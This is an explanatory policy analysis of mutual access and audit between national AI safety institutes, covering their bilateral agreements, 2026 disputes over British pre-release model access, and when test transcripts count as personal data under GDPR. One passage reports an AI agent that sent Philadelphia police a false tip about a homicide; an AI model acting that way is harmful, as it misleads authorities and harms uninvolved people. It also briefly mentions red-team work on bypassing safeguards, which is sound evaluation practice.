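# Mutual Access and Audit Between National AI Safety Institutes Under Domestic Data-Protection Law

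## What AI safety institutes are and what they might ask of each other

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its staff might check whether a model can break into a computer network or give real help to someone making a chemical weapon. They also try to bypass the developer's safeguards. Britain opened the first such body in 2023, and several other governments followed within about a year. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site after the Seoul summit of May 2024, lists three functions for these bodies: evaluating AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. Passing on information raises legal problems because an institute's tests produce some information that its government may not freely share.

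The general term "AI safety institute" covers bodies whose official names vary. Canada and Singapore, for example, each use that term in their institute's name, but the British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one has been renamed twice.

### Where the institutes sit and what they can demand

The British institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026. In July the UK government announced that it would divide up that department's functions and move responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). On 30 November the page of the institute's website carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed the institute in the old department. The move matters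 because a unit inside a department usually has no separate legal existence, so the department signs the agreements and is responsible for the data. Anyone relying on an arrangement that the old department signed has to check who is now responsible for it.

The British institute cannot compel developers to give it access to a model. It relies on voluntary agreements for access before deployment, and these proved fragile in the autumn of 2026. Politico reported that in September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined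 to submit a model. By 12 October access had resumed, at least in part. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reported that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the American government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among them but did not give the full list, and said that a country relying on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

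The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order telling agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the present name fits that order. CAISSI too works by consent. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also coordinates with the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security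 and the intelligence agencies, so a foreign institute that sends it a file has to consider who else may read it.

CAISSI's independence is now disputed. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that CAISSI has about ten million dollars a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, that it has no permanent director, and that it has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that a White House office now receives informal reports from CAISSI's staff.

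The United States also has a second, secret channel. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs a group of departments and agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, has a leading role. Its director sets the standards and decides which models meet them, as Mingyan Liu notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The framework is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September, a month after the White House settled the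 framework, that the public still could not read it. A British or Japanese institute that asks "the Americans" for a test result may therefore be asking a standards laboratory or an intelligence agency, and the two are unlikely to have the same disclosure rules.

The European Union's AI Office is the only regulator among these bodies. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it can request information from companies that provide AI models and apply sanctions to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. *AI Safety Institutes* treats this difference in powers as an obstacle to cooperation. A company may hesitate to give the British institute voluntary access to a model if the institute could pass its findings to an authority that can impose fines.

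The remaining examples are research and advisory bodies, and none of them began with a power to make a developer open a model:

- Canada placed its institute in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department.
- Australia chose the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.
- Japan's institute sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry.
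- South Korea put its own in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory.
- Singapore built its institute on the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University.

Data-protection law often treats a ministry, a public agency and a university differently. Two institutes that do the same tests may therefore have their files governed by quite different statutes, depending on the kind of body each belongs to.

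### The international network

The plan to link these institutes dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union announced a network for AI safety. Britain already had bilateral partnerships with the United States and Canada, under which it planned to exchange staff and information with each. Under the Seoul plan, members would share what they learned about the limits, capabilities and risks of AI models, and would monitor safety incidents around the world.

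The network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had been part of the Seoul announcement but are not on this list, and Kenya was added. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a closer focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

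In 2026 the members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference and completed their first best-practice document. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is for independent evaluators generally and covers how to define a test's aim, choose benchmarks, make two evaluations comparable, draw out a model's best performance, keep logs and find errors. Individual members added their own papers, and the Canadian one directly concerns sharing. It argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but hold back dangerous details, such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks. The institute's summary gives the reasons for holding back as misuse and the contamination of future tests (a model that has seen the questions in training will do too well on them), and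 does not list privacy as a reason.

Neither the 2025 announcement nor the 2026 account mentions one member opening its models or internal records to another, but demand for closer contact may be growing. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham offered other countries the British institute's expertise and capabilities (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Such help could range from advising on test design to testing a partner's material on its behalf.

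### Five requests, from methods to records

The least intrusive request one institute can make of another is for its testing methods: the questions it puts to a model, the code that runs the test and the rules for scoring. Much of this is already public, and it doesn't need to include personal data. But some methods are dangerous in themselves, such as a set of questions on making pathogens or a list of prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, and these call for more care than most test scores do.

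Results concern a particular company's product, often before its public release. When the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST announced that the institute planned to give both companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with its British counterpart. A score rarely reveals anything about a private individual, but it may well reveal a weakness that a rival or an attacker would like to know about, so *AI Safety Institutes* recommends secure channels for exchanging findings.

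A partner institute that wants to check a result will ask for the test transcripts. A transcript is the full record of a run: the tester's prompts, the model's replies and, if the model acts as an agent carrying out a multi-step task, each command it issued and each page it opened. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that a test may confirm that an agent booked the right flight, but only the full sequence of steps will show whether it made a serious mistake along the way. Such a complete record can also contain personal data, including the tester's user name and the names of people the agent came across. The Associated Press mentions an agent that sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The transcript of a run like that would presumably contain details of people who had never heard of the test.

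Access to the model itself lets the partner run its own tests. The partner may only be able to send prompts and read replies, or it may also get access to the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves). The institute that receives the request often has little access to give, because the developer owns the model and the developer's government may want a say in who gets access. Earlier in 2026, according to Business Standard, the American government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Taken literally, a ban of that kind would apply to a British scientist on secondment to an American laboratory as well as to one in London, so exchanging staff would not avoid it.

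The most intrusive request is to inspect the partner's own records. Strictly speaking, this is what mutual audit means, since one institute examines how the other tested a model or handled data. The visitors might want to see who opened a file, how long the staff kept it and what the institute and the developer sent each other. Some critics of the new American reporting line fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings, and a foreign institute that relies on those findings might reasonably want to see how they were reached. But these records contain personal data about the partner's employees and contacts, and they may contain material from other agencies that the partner has no right to show.

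These requests are ordered by how far they let one institute see into another, which is a poor guide to how sensitive any single item is. For example, a routine transcript with the names removed can be safer to send than a method for eliciting weapons advice.

### The legal terms

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable living person; some countries' laws call it "personal information". A person can be identifiable without being named, since a job title and a date may be enough to pick out one member of staff. A transfer means making personal data available to a recipient in another country, even if no file moves. For example, it is a transfer if a researcher in Singapore logs in to a server in London and reads a transcript containing personal data.

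Personal data is one of four kinds of restricted information, meaning information whose disclosure the law limits. Trade secrets are commercially valuable facts that a company keeps confidential, such as a model's weights. Classified material is information that a government has marked secret for security reasons. Export-controlled technology is equipment, software or know-how that people need official permission to send abroad and, in some countries, to show to a foreign national at home. One transcript can fall under all four kinds, and permission to share it under one set of rules does not satisfy the others.

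A public body also needs a legal power to disclose what it holds. The provision that grants this power, called a legal gateway, covers a given kind of information and a given recipient, and often a stated purpose. For example, a gateway for disclosure to the police does not permit disclosure to a foreign laboratory. Data-protection law still applies to any personal data disclosed through a gateway.

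Governments can put an arrangement between institutes in a treaty or a memorandum of understanding (MoU). A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, and a legislature can change domestic law to carry it out. An MoU is a written statement of what governments or agencies intend, and it normally creates no legal obligations. It is quick to sign and easy to revise, which suits a field where departments disappear and institutes change their names within a year. However, an MoU cannot by itself create a legal gateway for disclosure or lift a statutory prohibition. If the law forbids an institute to disclose a transcript, signing an MoU does not change that.

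A cooperative arrangement could still weaken such a prohibition in practice. Suppose one country's law bars its institute from collecting certain personal data, while a partner abroad collects the data lawfully and is willing to share. The first institute might then obtain from its partner what it could not collect itself, which would circumvent the law even if nobody planned it. Could an agreement for mutual access or audit between AI safety institutes let one of them obtain personal data or other restricted information that its own law, or its partner's, bars it from obtaining, and what would the agreement have to contain to prevent that?

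## What the existing agreements allow

Since April 2024, governments have signed at least eight agreements on cooperation between AI safety institutes. For most of them, only a summary or press release is public. The memorandum between Australia and Canada is the most useful to read closely because its full text is public and includes a clause on personal information.

### The Australia–Canada memorandum, clause by clause

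The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) is between that department and its Canadian counterpart, not the two institutes. Ayres and Charlton announced in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* that Charlton, an assistant minister, had signed it at the AI summit in India. But the published text names two officials as signatories, and the Canadian official signed on behalf of the head of the Canadian institute.

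Under Clause 2, the departments may exchange information on "AI technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations", develop tests jointly, study ways to reduce the risks of advanced systems and send staff to each other's institutes. "Evaluations" is broad enough to cover methods, results and probably transcripts. The listed activities do not include access to a model or to the partner's own records, though the departments can add other areas by mutual consent.

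In clause 5.1 the departments agree that the memorandum "does not authorise" the sharing of classified, sensitive or protected information that carries a security classification. The clause does not ban such sharing, so the two governments could still share a classified test result under a separate security agreement. It also covers only information that an official has marked with a classification, so it may not cover a transcript with fifty names in it or a developer's trade secret. For intellectual property, clause 4 refers the departments to separate instruments, such as non-disclosure agreements.

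Clause 5.2 makes every exchange subject to domestic law, policy and international obligations, and clause 9 repeats the rule for all activities under the memorandum. An official in Canberra who wants to send a transcript to Ottawa therefore needs a legal gateway in Australian law. How far clause 5.2 prevents circumvention depends on the wording of the recipient's law. If Canadian law barred the Canadian department from holding a certain kind of personal data, accepting a transcript that contained it would go against the memorandum as well as the law. But if Canadian law only restricted how the department may gather such data itself, the department could accept the transcript from Australia without going against the memorandum.

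Under clause 6, each department should keep what it receives confidential, subject to its own laws. A department that intends to disclose the material to someone else "will seek to provide reasonable notice" to the supplier and will tell the new recipient that the material is confidential. This is less strict than originator control, which requires the supplier's consent before a recipient passes anything on. Australia could object if the Canadian department planned to give an Australian transcript to the police or an intelligence agency, but clause 6 gives Australia no veto. The departments can agree on a different rule in a separate arrangement.

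The confidentiality clause also exempts information that is already public. Clause 6 would therefore not protect names and details that an agent copied from public web pages into a transcript, even though privacy law may still cover them.

Under clause 7.1, the departments "do not intend" the memorandum to cover the sharing of personal information, meaning information or opinions about people who are identified or whom the participants could reasonably identify. Under clause 7.2, if the departments find that an activity may lead to such sharing, or already has, each must comply with its own privacy law, which may require them to make a further written agreement.

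The memorandum puts personal information outside its intended scope but does not forbid anyone to send it. It does not require anyone to remove names from a file before sending it, warn the partner if some remain, or delete them afterwards, nor does it limit the use of personal information to testing. Australian or Canadian law may impose such duties, but the duties may differ between the two countries, and clause 7 does not settle which country's rules apply once a file is sent. The clause is adequate for exchanging test questions, but two institutes that wanted to exchange agent transcripts every week would need to negotiate other terms.

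No court can enforce the memorandum, because clause 12 says it is not legally binding. Under clause 11 the departments settle disputes about its meaning or application by consultation, without going to any court, tribunal or third party. A Canadian whose details reached Canberra unlawfully would presumably keep any remedy she has under Canadian privacy law, since clause 11 covers only disputes about the memorandum, but she could not rely on the memorandum itself. Either department can leave on six months' notice. They would then consult on "outstanding matters", which would have to cover every file already exchanged.

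Much therefore depends on the documents the departments make under the memorandum. They agreed to name contact points within 30 days of its taking effect and to settle on a workplan within 180 days. They may also add implementing arrangements on any area of cooperation, including information exchange. Rules for regularly exchanging transcripts would belong in one of these arrangements. The memorandum does not require the departments to publish these arrangements or show them to either parliament. It also provides no money for carrying them out, so each side would pay for its own redaction and record-keeping.

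### Seven other agreements

Britain and the United States signed the earliest of the eight agreements on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intend to develop a shared approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They also intend to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The mention of contracts is important because a developer's agreement with the British institute may forbid it to show a result to anyone else, including its American counterpart, even where the law would allow it.

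The British AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says the same deal includes an agreement to "share model access". The government's summary does not mention this, and neither does the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, which promises to share vital information about the capabilities and risks of models. The phrase may come from the full agreement, or a press officer may have added it, and nobody outside the two governments can tell which.

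The second British–American text is public in full. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, signed in September 2025, covers AI, civil nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technologies. Its first section, on AI, includes plans for joint research, computing power and exports, and one paragraph on the institutes. They are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The memorandum creates no binding obligations, and cooperation must stay within national law. It has no clause on personal data, test results or inspection. Its start also depends on substantive progress with a separate trade deal.

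Singapore concluded two agreements in November 2024. The one with Britain outlines ways to deepen cooperation, "including frameworks around information sharing and intellectual property rights", according to *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. This wording suggests that the detailed rules were still to come.

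Singapore's agreement with the European Union covers joint testing of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks). It also has the widest range of possible recipients. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) explains that the exchange of expert information may extend to universities, think tanks, companies and government agencies. A transcript would need much tighter limits on onward transfer than this. The AI Office, a regulator, is one of the participants, and the ministry's summary gives no rule on whether it may use a joint finding against a developer.

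The other three agreements date from 2026. Australia and Britain signed theirs in Canberra in May. *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes plans to share information on capabilities, risks and testing practice and to do joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also lists staff exchanges.

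In July the Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a memorandum without going through a ministry. They will exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Myuhng-Joo Kim, head of the Korean institute, said it saw itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa", which may reassure developers.

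In 2024 Britain and Canada planned secondments and shared computing power, and their ministers promised to work towards an MoU, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. They renewed the partnership in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces closer sharing of information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing group made up of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The announcement does not define sensitive reporting or give the rules for these channels, but it means that a civilian institute's findings could pass through channels built for intelligence and security agencies. The Australia–Canada memorandum, by contrast, does not authorise sharing any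 security-classified information.

The table compares the eight agreements. Where only a summary or an announcement is public, the full text may contain a clause that the table marks as "none mentioned".

| Agreement | Full text public? | What the parties share | Personal-data clause | Binding? | Right to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US, April 2024 | No, summary | Testing methods, research and other information, within law and contracts | None mentioned | Not stated | None mentioned |
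| UK–Singapore, November 2024 | No, summary | Research, knowledge, testing frameworks | None mentioned | Not stated | None mentioned |
| EU–Singapore, November 2024 | No, summary | Expertise, technical tools, joint tests | None mentioned | Not stated | None mentioned |
| US–UK technology memorandum, September 2025 | Yes | Best practice in measurement, staff | None | No | None |
| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | Yes | Information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations; staff | Outside intended scope; own law applies if sharing occurs | No | None |
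| UK–Australia, May 2026 | No, overview | Information on capabilities and risks, testing practice, research | None mentioned | Not stated | None mentioned |
| Canada–Korea, July 2026 | No, press release | Information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations | None mentioned | Not stated | None mentioned |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | No, announcement | Information on risks and capabilities, including through Five Eyes channels | None mentioned | Not stated | None mentioned |

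In June 2026 the standards agencies of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada signed a memorandum on shaping international AI rules (Jhoo, 2026, *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules*). This comparison excludes it because it concerns standards and doesn't give anyone access to a test.

### The missing right to audit

None of the eight agreements, as published or summarized, lets one institute inspect another's test logs or data handling. Six are public only in outline, so their unpublished texts could contain such a right. However, ministers who want to show close cooperation would have had good reason to mention it.

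Institutes do test models together, which partly substitutes for access to each other's files. Through the International Network, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has contributed to joint exercises on how countries test models, how AI works in different languages, and what risks agents create, including data leaks and fraud. If two institutes run the same test on the same model and get different scores, each learns something about the other's methods without opening its files. But a joint exercise won't show who read a transcript afterwards or how long the other institute kept it.

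The closest counter-example is a set of agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 it had signed with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators will get what each assessment needs, which may include model versions saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will also see records of flagged behaviour and interventions.

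Much of that list would suit an audit of an institute, which also has evaluation data, monitoring systems and staff to interview. OpenAI is opening its own laboratory, so it can give consent itself. An institute's files, however, contain developers' secrets and perhaps other agencies' material, and the institute cannot waive those parties' rights.

### The dispute over British access in 2026

The British–American agreements settled little about access to models, as events in 2026 showed. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the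 House of Lords in June that the institute had also had early access to another Anthropic model, Fable.

By then the American government had already placed an export-control order on Anthropic, and the company pulled both models, Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. One speaker in the Lords said Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not an American citizen.

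In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which was still unreleased, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By August the White House was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic, CNBC's sources said. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* notes that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

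On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, and for the first time the British institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

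The request to withhold new models pending an American review, which Politico disclosed on 24 September, came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the reason was "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a letter in which the British institute's director pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release that month. Both accounts can be true if American authorities had finished reviewing Astra first; otherwise, the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

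The administration reversed its position in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain had kept its access. The Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the change. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. None of these accounts mentions a written agreement.

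Neither British–American memorandum appears to have helped with access. When reporters asked Narayan about it, he spoke of a long-standing relationship built on trust, The Indian Express reported. He had no stronger basis for claiming access in the published texts. The developers can refuse to submit a model, and the White House can ask them to refuse or force them to with an export order.

British law does not provide statutory powers to access models, an absence that a House of Commons committee listed in November among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Such a law might require a company that does business in Britain to submit its models, but it would be much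 harder to enforce if an American export order forbade the company to comply.

The same problem could affect test records. Suppose the Canadian institute asks the British one for transcripts from a test of an unreleased American model. Even if the British institute has the files and is willing to send them, the developer's contract may forbid it, and the US government may object even though it is not a party to the UK–Canada partnership. Canada might not even know what to ask for. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026, when answering a parliamentary question about which developers had given the British institute early access, Narayan declined to provide a "running commentary" on models under test.

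### The Paris Declaration and the US–China channel

Two wider diplomatic commitments from autumn 2026 also concern what states will exchange. On 9 November, nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Declaration. Canada, France, Japan and Britain signed, but the other six original members of the International Network, including the United States, are not listed as signatories, and neither is China.

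The firmest commitment to exchange in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. The signatories did not define "non-sensitive" or mention personal data. Because anyone could read the published files, an institute would have to remove personal details more thoroughly than it might for one trusted partner, but any institute could then use the files without a bilateral agreement. The findings a partner most wants, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, are likely to stay out of the repository.

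The signatories promised less on incidents. They recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments did commit to offering secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. A whistleblower's report will often identify the employee who made it and the colleagues it concerns, but the declaration has no rule on whether one government may pass such a report to another.

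The United States and China have agreed on a narrower exchange. In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, decided to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Before the two leaders met again in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would not obviously require sharing transcripts or giving access to models.

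The incident channel could carry more personal data. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would operate each end of the channel. The answers affect what personal data is sent and how it might be used. A report that an AI agent had broken into a Chinese server might include account names and access logs, which an intelligence agency could use differently from a civilian ministry. But the researcher Christopher LaRoche was thinking of using the channel to assure the other government that no deliberate attack was under way, which would require little or no personal data.

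## Finding the personal data in what institutes exchange

The Australia–Canada memorandum is not intended to cover personal information, so an official in Canberra who wants to send a file to Ottawa under it has to find out whether the file contains any. Searching for names is not enough, because a transcript can still identify someone after every name is removed, and the names a search finds may be ones a test designer made up, which identify nobody.

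### The test for identifiability

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information that relates to a person is personal data if its holder, or anyone else, could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Whether they are reasonably likely to use a given means depends on cost, time, the available technology and what other information they can get. For example, if a transcript mentions the night nurse at a village clinic on 3 May, a stranger may be unable to identify her, but anyone who can see the clinic's rota can.

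So the same sentence may identify the nurse to one reader and not to another. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this problem in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments, replacing identities with codes, and sent them to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed.

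According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person. If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board's (SRB's) duty to inform people depended on what the SRB knew when it collected their comments. Before sending the comments to Deloitte, it had to tell people that it would do so, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court also held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it, so there is no need to examine its content or purpose to establish the link.

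The case concerned the regulation that binds EU institutions, but according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Court read the GDPR's almost identical definition of personal data the same way. The ruling is therefore relevant to both the AI Office in Brussels and the French institute. Britain's data-protection regulator applies a similar test. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, notes that under the regulator's guidance, data may be effectively anonymous to a recipient who has no means of identifying people and is not reasonably likely to obtain any.

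If the French institute replaces the names in a set of agent transcripts with codes, keeps the key and sends the files to the AI Office, the transcripts remain personal data for the French institute, which has to consider what it must tell the people in them. They may not be personal data for the AI Office, but only if the codes prevent it from identifying those people. Codes hide identities less well in a transcript than in a spreadsheet. If the agent opened a local news story, the transcript may contain whole paragraphs of it, and someone at the AI Office could find the missing name by pasting one sentence into a search engine.

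Whether data is anonymous also depends on what the recipient can learn from others. A university laboratory might be unable to identify the person behind an internet address, while an institute whose government colleagues hold connection records might do so easily. The French institute therefore has to judge whether its coded transcripts are anonymous separately for each member of the International Network that would receive them.

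### The EU's proposed change to the definition

The European Commission has proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposed wording, given in National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a potential later recipient could. A coded transcript could therefore fall outside the GDPR while a partner institute held it, even if a police force that might receive it next could name everyone in it.

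In February 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR applied consistently across Europe, objected that the proposal would narrow the definition further than the Court had. They pointed to the Court's statement that impersonal data may become personal once a recipient with the means to identify people has it.

On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, chose a different text. It would keep the current definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). It would also align the regulation that covers EU institutions, including the AI Office, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

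The privacy group noyb nevertheless thinks the Council's text narrows the definition. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, noyb believes that user IDs, internet addresses and even social security numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Both accounts can be true, because a new article can change how a definition works without changing its words.

None of this was law by 10 November 2026, when Lewis Silkin described the text as a negotiating position. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, anyone drafting an arrangement should work from the existing definition and the Court's ruling.

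### Seven kinds of material

The table applies the test to what institutes might send each other. The second column gives a starting assumption that someone has to check for each file.

| Material | Likely to contain personal data? | Whose? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Seldom | People who appear in examples | Ask who wrote the questions and whether the details are invented |
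| Scores | Seldom | The staff who judged the answers | Count how many people's work lies behind each figure |
| Transcripts | Often, if the agent used real websites or accounts | Testers, and anyone in the pages and messages the agent opened | Read every step, including what each tool returned |
| Users' conversations | Almost always | Users and the people they write about | Assume that they do, and read a sample to see how sensitive they are |
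| Training data | Almost always, for a general-purpose model | Authors and subjects of web pages, and perhaps users | Examine the list of sources and the filters the developer applied |
| Model weights | Depends on the model | People in the training data | Ask for tests of what people can get out of the model |
| Staff details | Always | Staff, contractors and contacts at developers | Look in logs, comments and file properties as well as the text |

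Test questions often need to include a person, but that person can usually be fictional. For example, a designer testing whether an agent sends a message to the wrong recipient might invent two contacts with the same name. Contact details need closer checking than names, because an invented email address or telephone number may belong to a real person.

Even an average score can be personal data if it describes very few people. In one joint exercise, institutes compared automated scorers' judgements with human annotators' and published the rate of disagreement for each language. If a single annotator judged all the answers in a language, that rate partly describes her work, and her colleagues would know whose it was.

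A user's conversation with a model would normally reach an institute through the developer, perhaps as part of an inquiry into misuse. A user who asks a chatbot to improve an angry letter about his landlord has expressed an opinion, so by the Court's point about opinions, the text relates to him as well as to the landlord. Even without his account name, the letter may give his address, his health and his family circumstances. An automated search would miss much of this because people describe themselves in ways that no list of keywords covers.

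Training data can include the same kind of conversation, along with text scraped from news sites, social media, forums and personal web pages. Many of the people in the data have never used the developer's product. An institute can't read the whole collection, so it has to rely on the developer's records of the sources and of what the developer filtered out. If those records are poor, it is safest to assume that the collection contains personal data, some of it sensitive.

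Staff details are easy to overlook because they are incidental to the exchange. They include the name of the person who last edited a spreadsheet and the user account that started a test. An annotator's comment that a colleague has misjudged an answer is personal data about both of them.

### What the joint exercises exchanged

The published reports on the International Network's three joint testing exercises are the best public record of what institutes send one another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports to establish what each member did, and found no later exercise published by October 2026.

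In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on three sets of questions, one of them in 14 languages. Other members gave "input", but the report does not name them.

In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on its own testing platform. The exercise used more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Japan did much of the translation and ran its own tests, Australia ran tests in Mandarin, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea judged answers that the leading institutes had produced and wrote the analysis for their languages. They had to do this by hand because the automated scorer was unreliable. In Japanese, it disagreed with human reviewers 18.9% of the time.

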